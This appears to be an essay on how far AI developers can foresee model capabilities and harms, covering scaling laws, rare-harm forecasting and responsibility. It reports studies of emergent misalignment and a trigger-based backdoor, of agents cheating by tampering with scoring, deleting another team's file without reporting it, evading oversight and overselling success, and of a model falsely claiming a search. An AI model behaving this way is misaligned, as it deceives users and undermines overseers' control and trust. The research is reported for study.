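OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report describes how engineers predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. They also predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much. At least one practical ability was therefore foreseeable, but researchers disagree about how typical this case is.

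### Is the jump in the ability or in the scoring?

Two 2022 papers reported that abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called the abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

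Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^50.

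| Accuracy per token | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 60% |

If a long answer counts as right only when every token is right, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 will seem to have no ability for most of that time and then to acquire it quickly. Small tests make this worse. A model that gets 0.5% of answers entirely right has about a 60% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions, but less than a 1% chance on a test of 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement was smooth.

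Sudden improvements can still be dangerous, because many harmful abilities matter only when the whole task succeeds. A program written to break into a computer, for example, is no use to a criminal if it is 95% correct but fails. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer could have predicted the jump by tracking accuracy per token, extrapolating it and calculating the success rate for whole answers. The forecast would be rough. If she expected 0.98 per token and got 0.99, the model would get a 50-token answer right 60% of the time, where she had predicted 36%. She would also need to have chosen the right task to track.

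### Jumps that depend on luck

Changing the metric does not remove every jump in performance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trace some of the remaining jumps to chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Researchers who study scaling usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a jump is due to size or to a lucky seed.

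Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. The sums in training had up to 35 digits, and the test used 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer sums and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring alone had not created them.

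Gradual change can look sudden when a researcher trains only one model of each size. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of learning a skill at the smallest of three sizes, 50% at the middle size and 80% at the largest. About 64% of the time, the researcher will see failure up to some size and success at every size above it. She may conclude that the skill emerged at that point, while a colleague using different random seeds may find that it emerged at another size or not find it at all.

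Training large language models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, randomized the last part of it, and trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models could not answer in the required format. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 did about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times the size did so consistently at 10%. The experiment shows how results can vary between training runs, but the skill was modest, and randomizing one part of a model may not have the same effect as training it from scratch.

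These results give some support to Søgaard and Stamatiou's emphasis on the randomness of training. Before training, a developer may be able to estimate only the probability that her model will have some ability. After training, she can remove that uncertainty by testing the one network she has. Randomness may even help her predict what a large model will do before she trains it, because in the addition task some small models succeeded at sizes where most failed. If she trains several small models and one has a dangerous skill, larger ones probably will too.

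### How often do forecasts succeed?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed a smooth, predictable relation between pretraining loss and performance. On some of the other 28, performance got worse as loss improved, or got better and then worse. On the rest, results were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or jumped. The 39% therefore measures how often one simple kind of forecast fits, and many of the other tasks did not involve abilities that appear suddenly.

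Details of the set-up also mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlighted three on which the groups' results followed different patterns. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in the other, although the studies differed in small details such as the number of answer choices. A reading test seemed to show no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice, and point out that neural networks were notoriously difficult to train until researchers learned how.

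Other studies have found more order. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They related the loss on ordinary text, L₁, to the loss on the correct answers to test questions, L₂, with the formula

L₂ ≈ K × (L₁ − E₁)^k + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the models could reach, and K and k are constants. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the size of the model hardly did, and neither did replacing the transformer with a very different design called Mamba. Two models that train on the same data and reach the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests.

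The formula fitted even where a model's answers never became better than guesses. Like Schaeffer's partial credit, this suggests that loss can show improvement before a test score does. But a developer cannot tell from the loss when the score will rise, because the right answer may become more probable while a wrong one is still more probable.

The correspondence is also more useful to some developers than to others. A company that repeats another's training data and reaches the same loss can learn from the earlier model what its own will do, but the first company to reach a given loss has no earlier model to learn from. Training data, which affect the forecast most, also rarely stay the same for long. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs,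 and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Forecasting methods are also improving. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network to predict how other networks' accuracy would change during training. The usual method relies on a model's average loss, which can be the same for two models that predict different words poorly. Their network uses the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens, along with its test scores so far. Given the first fifth of a training run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method's average error was 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. Some tasks remained hard to predict, with an average error of more than 5 points on one reading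 test.

This foresight is useful, and the developer gets it while she can still stop the training run. But training must already have begun, and she must have a test for the ability. The largest models in the study had 12 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved doing harm.

#### The effort a forecast takes

Some failures to find a scaling law may come from trying too few training settings. Developers choose settings such as the step size before each training run, and small models are very sensitive to them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on larger ones, up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clear but gave weak forecasts, which became accurate only with 256.

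Their other measurements suggest why. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result. Four random tries would miss all of them about 72% of the time, and 64 tries about 0.5% of the time. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% came close, so larger models are easier to tune.

This bears on whether ignorance is culpable. The smallest of these models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. If a company could have made a good forecast by running a few hundred small experiments, it can hardly claim that nobody could have known. That defence is stronger where small errors accumulate over a long extrapolation, a problem that Lourie and colleagues also found and did not solve by tuning. Their forecasts are also only of loss, and predicting a particular ability from loss raises all the difficulties of the 46 tasks again.

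### When the trend in loss changes

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents these losses as a measure that AI companies could share when they agree on safety standards. Pachocki considers pretraining simpler but less interpretable than most other techniques, which he describes as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from it. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a summary for the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level of loss. The middle column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

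| Loss | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | New abilities, as yet unknown |

Only about ten percentage points separate a model that could hold a conversation from one that solved problems mathematicians had worked on for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (cited in the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI could have predicted a future model's loss quite precisely without knowing what the model would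 be able to do.

The last row of the table shows that OpenAI expects abilities that it cannot name and for which, according to 杨, no test exists yet. This is some foresight, since it gives the company a reason to be careful, but it is too vague to guide any specific precaution.

The trend over time also changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate but takes about one at the later rate, so safeguards planned around the earlier trend would have come much too late.

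People inside OpenAI may have been less surprised. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, anyone who knew this had good reason to expect the sudden change. A scaling law predicts loss from parameters and data, not from the date, so a break in the yearly trend does not by itself show that the law failed. Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. It doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

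Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, grants that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

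Future breaks may be harder to anticipate. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in pretraining methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A developer would have to forecast those discoveries before forecasting the abilities of models built with the new methods.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise concludes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The evidence supports this as a description of what researchers can predict today. They can often predict loss, and they can predict some abilities, but for many others nobody has yet found a method that works. These experiments don't show that such a method is impossible. Random seeds come closest to a limit in principle, because the only known way to learn what a particular seed will produce is to train the network,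 but researchers can still estimate the odds of different outcomes.

### Emergent misalignment

Most evidence about what experts could have foreseen comes from hindsight, when the result already seems obvious. The one case in which researchers asked experts beforehand concerns a surprising change in behavior after further training, rather than an ability that appeared as models got larger.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with code that contains a security flaw and does not mention the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending dangerous actions or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

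In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile. The flawed code alone was evidently not enough to make models hostile, and it seemed to matter whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving its user.

Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experiments and results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is good evidence that an ordinary developer could not have been expected to predict the results in 2024, but weaker evidence that she could not have discovered them by testing. If 20% of answers to those questions are abnormal, the chance that 20 answers would all look normal is only about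 1%. The test was easy to run, but she would have had to think of running it on a model she had only taught to program.

Even then there was some reason to run the test. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that further training could weaken a model's safety training, even when the new examples were harmless. A careful company would therefore have repeated its general safety tests after any such change. Those tests might well have found the problem, even though the company would have predicted a different result.

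Publication changed what developers could be expected to know. Within months, other researchers had produced the effect with bad medical, risky financial and reckless extreme-sports advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. A company might train a chatbot on its old customer emails, many of which contain misleading advice, and find that the chatbot encourages a customer to hurt himself. In 2024 the company could truthfully have said that experts did not expect such a thing, but by 2026 it could not. The network would be equally deep and opaque in both years, so the excuse must have failed because of what people had learned about networks in general.

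### From surprise to release

A developer who has no idea what her next model will be able to do still makes at least two decisions about it: whether to train it and whether to release it. By the time she makes the second, the model exists and can be tested. Her inability to foresee an ability before training therefore doesn't excuse the release, just as a chemist's inability to predict a new compound's effects before making it wouldn't excuse him for selling it untested. The developer needs to show that reasonable tests of the finished model would also have missed the ability, and that she had no other warning of it.

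Not knowing before training what a model will be able to do matters more for harm that occurs before release than after it. Someone may steal the model, employees may start using it in their work, or it may do damage during testing. The developer can guard against much of this without knowing which abilities to expect, by isolating a new model until she has tested it. If she connects an untested model to the internet, she has chosen to put other people at risk while she finds out what it can do.

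Ganguli and colleagues stressed in 2022 that language models accept an unlimited range of requests, so even after thousands of tests, a developer may not learn that a model can do something until somebody asks it to. Tests might also miss behavior that is too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary size, or that disappears when a model detects that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

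A test could miss emergent misalignment entirely. In one version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain trigger. The model then gave hostile answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present. A customer who did not know the trigger could have tested this model at length and found nothing wrong. Whoever planted the trigger, however, would be in the same position as the company with the backdoored loan network.

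The abilities a test finds also depend on how people use the model. In another 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model school mathematics problems. It solved 18% of them when the prompt contained example questions with answers, and 57%, with the same parameters, when the examples also showed the reasoning step by step. A tester who used only the first kind of prompt would have greatly underestimated the model, and could not have used the second kind before someone invented it. Reinforcement learning can add far more ability, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows, and so can connecting a model to software tools.

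A test before release therefore measures what a model can do with the methods its testers know. A developer has a fair excuse if someone later finds a method that no reasonable team would have thought of. But after PaLM and o3, developers know that people usually get more out of a model than its first tests revealed, so they can foresee that more capabilities will be found, even if they cannot say which ones. Their options then depend on how they release the model. A developer who keeps it on her own servers can test it again whenever a new method appears, and restrict it if the results are bad. If she publishes the parameters, she gives up that control before anyone knows what the model can do.

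## Predictable rates and unpredictable single outputs

A developer who can't say what her model will tell a particular user may still be able to say how often it will do harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, such as a dangerous dose to someone who asks about a medicine, and people send it 100 million queries a day. The expected number of harmful answers is

100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100 a day

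If the queries are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count (a measure of how much it varies around its average) is about √100 = 10. The count will be between 90 and 110 on roughly two days in three. Over a year, the developer can expect 36,500 harmful answers, give or take about 190, or half a percent.

A user who sends ten queries a day has about a 1 in 270 chance of receiving a harmful answer within a year, but nobody, including the developer, can predict which users will receive one.

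The narrow range of 90 to 110 depends on the harms being independent of one another. If thousands of people copy the same bad prompt, the harms will come in bursts. The average may still be 100 a day, but some days will have far more.

### Testing for rare harms

The developer first has to estimate the rate. Suppose she tries 3,000 queries and sees no harmful answer. If the rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is one in a thousand and smaller when p is higher. She can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. In general, n tests with no harmful answer support an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

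Even if the rate of harmful answers is known to be below one in a thousand, a system that handles 100 million queries a day could still give almost 100,000 harmful answers daily. If the true rate is one in a million, 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

To bring the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers down to one in a million, a tester needs three million tests that produce no harmful answers. At a cent each, they would cost $30,000, which is little for a large company. But people can't read three million answers, so software has to check them, and if it misses half of the harmful ones, the tester needs twice as many tests. The test queries also have to resemble the ones that users will send.

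In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations between people and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 types of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to its real conversations and compared the rates.

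OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. When a rate changed by at least that factor between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, a type of misbehavior they consistently missed would not have counted as an error.

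Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and told the user it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to reduce.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That is disappointing for the method, but it supports the case for foresight. If one model's rates are often a good guide to the next model's, a developer with an older model in use can make a reasonable forecast with almost no extra work. The developer needs the simulation mainly for the rates that change, and for those it was more accurate than assuming no change for 8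 of 11 types.

Outsiders can also make forecasts, though less accurate ones. When OpenAI's researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used the company's own recent data.

The simulation can't measure behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so it would not reliably measure the one-in-a-million harm. OpenAI also warns that a run of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

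### Extrapolating to outputs nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast harms that never occur during testing. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it is harmful, whereas an ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. The model may refuse two queries ten times each, although one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other of one in a billion. An ordinary test would give the same result for both, even though the first is a million times more likely to produce a harmful answer on any given try.

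The forecast depends on the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that under certain conditions the top of the range follows a simple curve:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fitted the constants C and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extended the curve to larger n.

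Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−8 of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on this curve it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and one in 100,000 should reach about 1 in 2,400. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answers could therefore predict that wider use will include queries over 400 times as likely to elicit one as the worst query she tested.

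In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 of these queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst single query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten.

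They also compared their curve with a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to all the queries, most of which are harmless. The simpler method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model she should have held back.

A forecast can be useful even if it is only accurate to within a factor of ten. For the chatbot, a forecast of 100 harmful answers a day would mean anything from 10 to 1,000. If even ten a day would be unacceptable, the developer knows enough to hold the model back.

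Small probabilities also add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one produces a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Someone who sends 3,000 queries, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who considers only one query at a time may therefore judge a model safe even though a patient attacker would probably succeed.

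The experiments were easier than real forecasting in several ways. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, though the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers, checked for a telltale keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They did not test beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 1,000 tests to 100 million queries a day is a hundred-thousandfold increase. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which often fails in use, partly because attackers change their queries when the first ones don't work.

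### Random draws and long calculations

None of these methods identifies which user will be harmed next. One reason is that the model samples words at random. Developers can switch this off by setting the temperature to zero, and the same query should then always get the same answer.

In practice, language models run at temperature zero often didn't give the same answer to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

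Horace He and colleagues traced the variation to other users' requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds after each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally gives a different token the highest score. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

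How much harm removing the randomness would prevent depends on where the harm comes from. If every query had the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the most likely answer was always harmless, removing the randomness would prevent nearly all of the 100 daily harms. If instead one query in a million always got a harmful answer and the others never did, the rate would be the same, but removing the randomness would prevent nothing. It would increase harm if some query had a 60% chance of a bad answer made up of the most likely tokens, because everyone who sent that query would then get that answer.

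Repeatable answers also help a developer investigate complaints, because she can run the user's query again and see what went wrong. With random sampling, she might run it a thousand times and get only good answers, so she may have to rely on a record of the original conversation.

Even without randomness, a language model is complex enough that running it may be close to the fastest way to find out exactly what it will write for a particular query. Computer scientists have proved that some calculations have no substantial shortcut, but nobody has proved this of a particular language model. It is often possible to make a good guess at the output without such a shortcut.

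A developer who has to run the model to learn its output may still be able to foresee a particular harm, since she can have another program check each answer before the user sees it, which adds a short delay. But she can't do this at the time of release, because the next day's 100 million queries don't exist yet. Much of what she doesn't know at that point is therefore about her users. Even the maker of a perfectly transparent tool, such as a kitchen knife, doesn't know which users will cut themselves.

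### Guarantees that hold only on average

Even if nobody can foresee each error, a system might still give a reliable measure of its uncertainty. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, offers a mathematical guarantee of that reliability. It works with any model, however opaque, because it uses only the model's outputs.

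Suppose a network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant is run on 999 past images with known diagnoses. The system sets a threshold so that, in 900 of the 999 images, the network gave the correct diagnosis at least that probability. If the threshold is 30%, the system lists every diagnosis to which the network gives at least 30% for a new patient. If the network gives 85% to benign and 15% to malignant, the list contains only "benign". If it gives 60% and 40%, the list contains both, and the radiologist has a reason to order a biopsy.

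At least 90% of such lists will contain the right answer. If the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, her image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 900 is 90%. The proof doesn't require the network to be accurate, but a bad network will produce longer lists.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so a system can meet it while failing a whole group of them. If 10% of tumors are malignant, a system could list the right diagnosis for every benign tumor, miss every cancer, and still be right 90% of the time. A developer can prevent this by calibrating separately on malignant tumors, which gives cancer patients a guarantee of their own. But that guarantee is an average over cancer patients, so the system may still do badly on some rare type of cancer.

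Using ever smaller groups doesn't produce a guarantee for each individual. Vovk, in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. When patients vary continuously, any finite set of records is compatible with a small group, absent from the records, for whom the network is always wrong. To protect such a group without knowing who belongs to it, the system would have to list almost every diagnosis for almost everyone.

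This is a limit in principle, and it supports Lang and colleagues' claim of an anticipatory gap between a known margin of error and the individual patient. But it is not specific to deep networks, since the theorem applies equally to a pocket calculator or an experienced doctor. We get around it by making assumptions, such as that similar tumors behave similarly, which are often reasonable but never guaranteed.

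### Do rates differ between developers?

Søgaard and Stamatiou's dilemma, that a developer is responsible for all of her network's outputs or for none, seems to leave no room for holding a careless developer more accountable than a careful one. This is harder to accept because some networks misbehave more often than others, and the difference is measurable.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published measurements of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test, averaged over 25 scenarios, of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

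OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference, and the company does not fully explain it either, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. Small differences between the models with the lowest rates are less reliable because each scenario variant ran only five times. The estimate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

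Other tests give different rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates in its cybersecurity tests ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. If the runs were independent, that gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. OpenAI's models cheated more often than Anthropic's in these tests, but its newer models did best in Gray Swan's, so a low rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

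Rates in real use are harder to get. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% and of overselling success in about another 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert.

These figures show that developers are not all in the same position. Someone who releases an agent that cheats in most runs, when others have got the rate below 1%, has at least to explain why hers is so much higher. She might say that her model is much cheaper, or that her customers use it only where cheating does no damage. But she can't say that nobody could have known of the risk, and neither can a company that reads the figures and then puts the worse agent in charge of its shared storage.

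### Blame, or only compensation?

Suppose the developer correctly predicted that the chatbot would give 100 harmful answers a day, released it, and one of those answers caused a death. On the views of Matthias and of Baum and colleagues, forecasting the rate is not enough to make her responsible for that death.

If a man poisons one of the million bottles of juice in a warehouse, he doesn't know who will buy it or when, and each buyer's risk is only one in a million. Nobody would accept this as an excuse, because he knows that somebody will probably drink it, and we ask for no more foresight than that. Even Zimmerman, who demands more exact foresight, could count the death as foreseen, since the man expected a poisoning. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough in the poisoner's case, it is hard to see why it should not be enough in the developer's, especially since she can predict the number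 of victims so precisely.

It doesn't follow that she is to blame. Anyone who opens a highway or sells a million cars can be practically certain that people will die as a result, but we don't usually blame road engineers for those deaths. Similarly, the oral polio vaccine used in the United States until 2000 paralyzed roughly one person for every 2.4 million doses. Health authorities knew the rate but couldn't predict who would be paralyzed. While polio was spreading, the vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused.

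The poisoner and the health authorities have the same kind of knowledge but differ in justification. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but pleads ignorance or lack of control, while someone who offers a justification denies that it was wrong. The responsibility gap argument depends on the developer having an excuse, and a developer who knew the rate can't plead ignorance of harms of that kind. She has to defend the release itself by showing that the benefits were large enough, that she couldn't reasonably have lowered the rate, and that the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it or at least stood to gain.

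The oral polio vaccine also shows that a risk can become much harder to justify even when its rate has hardly changed. By the 1980s, the wild virus had stopped spreading in the United States, and the vaccine caused nearly all the remaining cases there. An injected vaccine that could not cause polio was available, and the country switched to it in 2000. Similarly, a developer whose rate of harm was the lowest anyone could achieve last year may find that rate harder to defend once a competitor achieves a lower one.

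Some people will think that a known rate calls for compensation and not for blame. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard survives by breaking into an empty cabin and burning the furniture. He does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the damage. If releasing the chatbot was justified, the developer may likewise owe something to the people it harms without deserving blame. Some laws that make companies pay regardless of fault follow similar reasoning. Knowing the rate makes the duty easier to meet, because the developer can set the money aside before anyone is hurt. At 100 harms a day and an average of $10,000 each, she would need a million dollars a day, or one cent per query.

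Compensation alone is not enough when the developer could have prevented some of the harm. If a cheap precaution would have cut the harms from 100 a day to 50 and she chose to pay the victims instead, she has treated their injuries as a business expense. People can reasonably resent this even after they have been paid, and no payment is adequate for a death.

It can also be hard to tell which victims suffered the avoidable harms. The developer who skipped the precaution is to blame for about 50 harms a day, but perhaps not for any particular one. If the precaution was a filter on the outputs, someone could run the recorded answers through it now and see which it would have stopped. If it was further training, and the software samples at random, we can say only that each victim would have been less likely to be harmed. There may be no fact about which of them would have been spared. A victim's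 family can then truthfully say that the developer was careless but still not know whether her carelessness caused their loss.

This difficulty is real, but it also arises for polluters and drug makers. It limits what we can say about one victim, not whether the developer did wrong. Luck also affects compensation and blame differently. If chance brings 80 harms one day and 120 the next, the developer owes compensation to more people on the second day, but she has not behaved any worse. If she deserves blame, it is for accepting that rate of harm when she could have had a lower one.

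A developer may have an excuse if her forecast is badly wrong. If she reasonably expected 100 harms a day and 2,100 occur, an error as large as the one for GPT-5.4's browser trick, she didn't knowingly accept the other 2,000. But at that rate, a check of three million of the day's answers should find about 60 harmful ones instead of the three she expected. If she leaves the chatbot running unchanged after that, she is accepting the higher rate.

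## Failures when deployed systems meet conditions unlike their training

A forecast based on test results assumes that the system will receive the same kinds of input in use as in the tests. That assumption is false under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from those in the tests. Hospitals, road regulators and AI companies have recorded failures after such shifts, and their records sometimes show who had warning of the failures.

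### What can change

Let x be an input, such as an email, and y the correct answer, such as "spam" or "wanted". The conditions in use can differ from those in testing in three ways:

- Changed inputs (covariate shift): P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A filter trained on office mail moves to a clinic, where people write about chest pain, but a sensible person would still label any given message the same way.
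- Changed frequencies of outcomes (label shift): P(y) changes, while spam and wanted mail each look the same as before. For example, spam rises from half of all mail to nine-tenths.
- A changed relation between the two (concept shift): P(y|x) changes. A message saying "your test results are attached" is genuine for years, until criminals start to copy it.

Suppose a spam filter quarantines every message that mentions tablets and no others. Its developer tests it on 1,000 spam messages, of which 800 advertise tablets, and 1,000 wanted messages from an office, of which 10 mention them. The filter catches 80% of the spam and wrongly quarantines 1% of the wanted mail. At a clinic the spam is the same, but 400 of every 1,000 wanted messages mention tablets, because patients write about their prescriptions. There, the unchanged filter quarantines 40% of the wanted mail.

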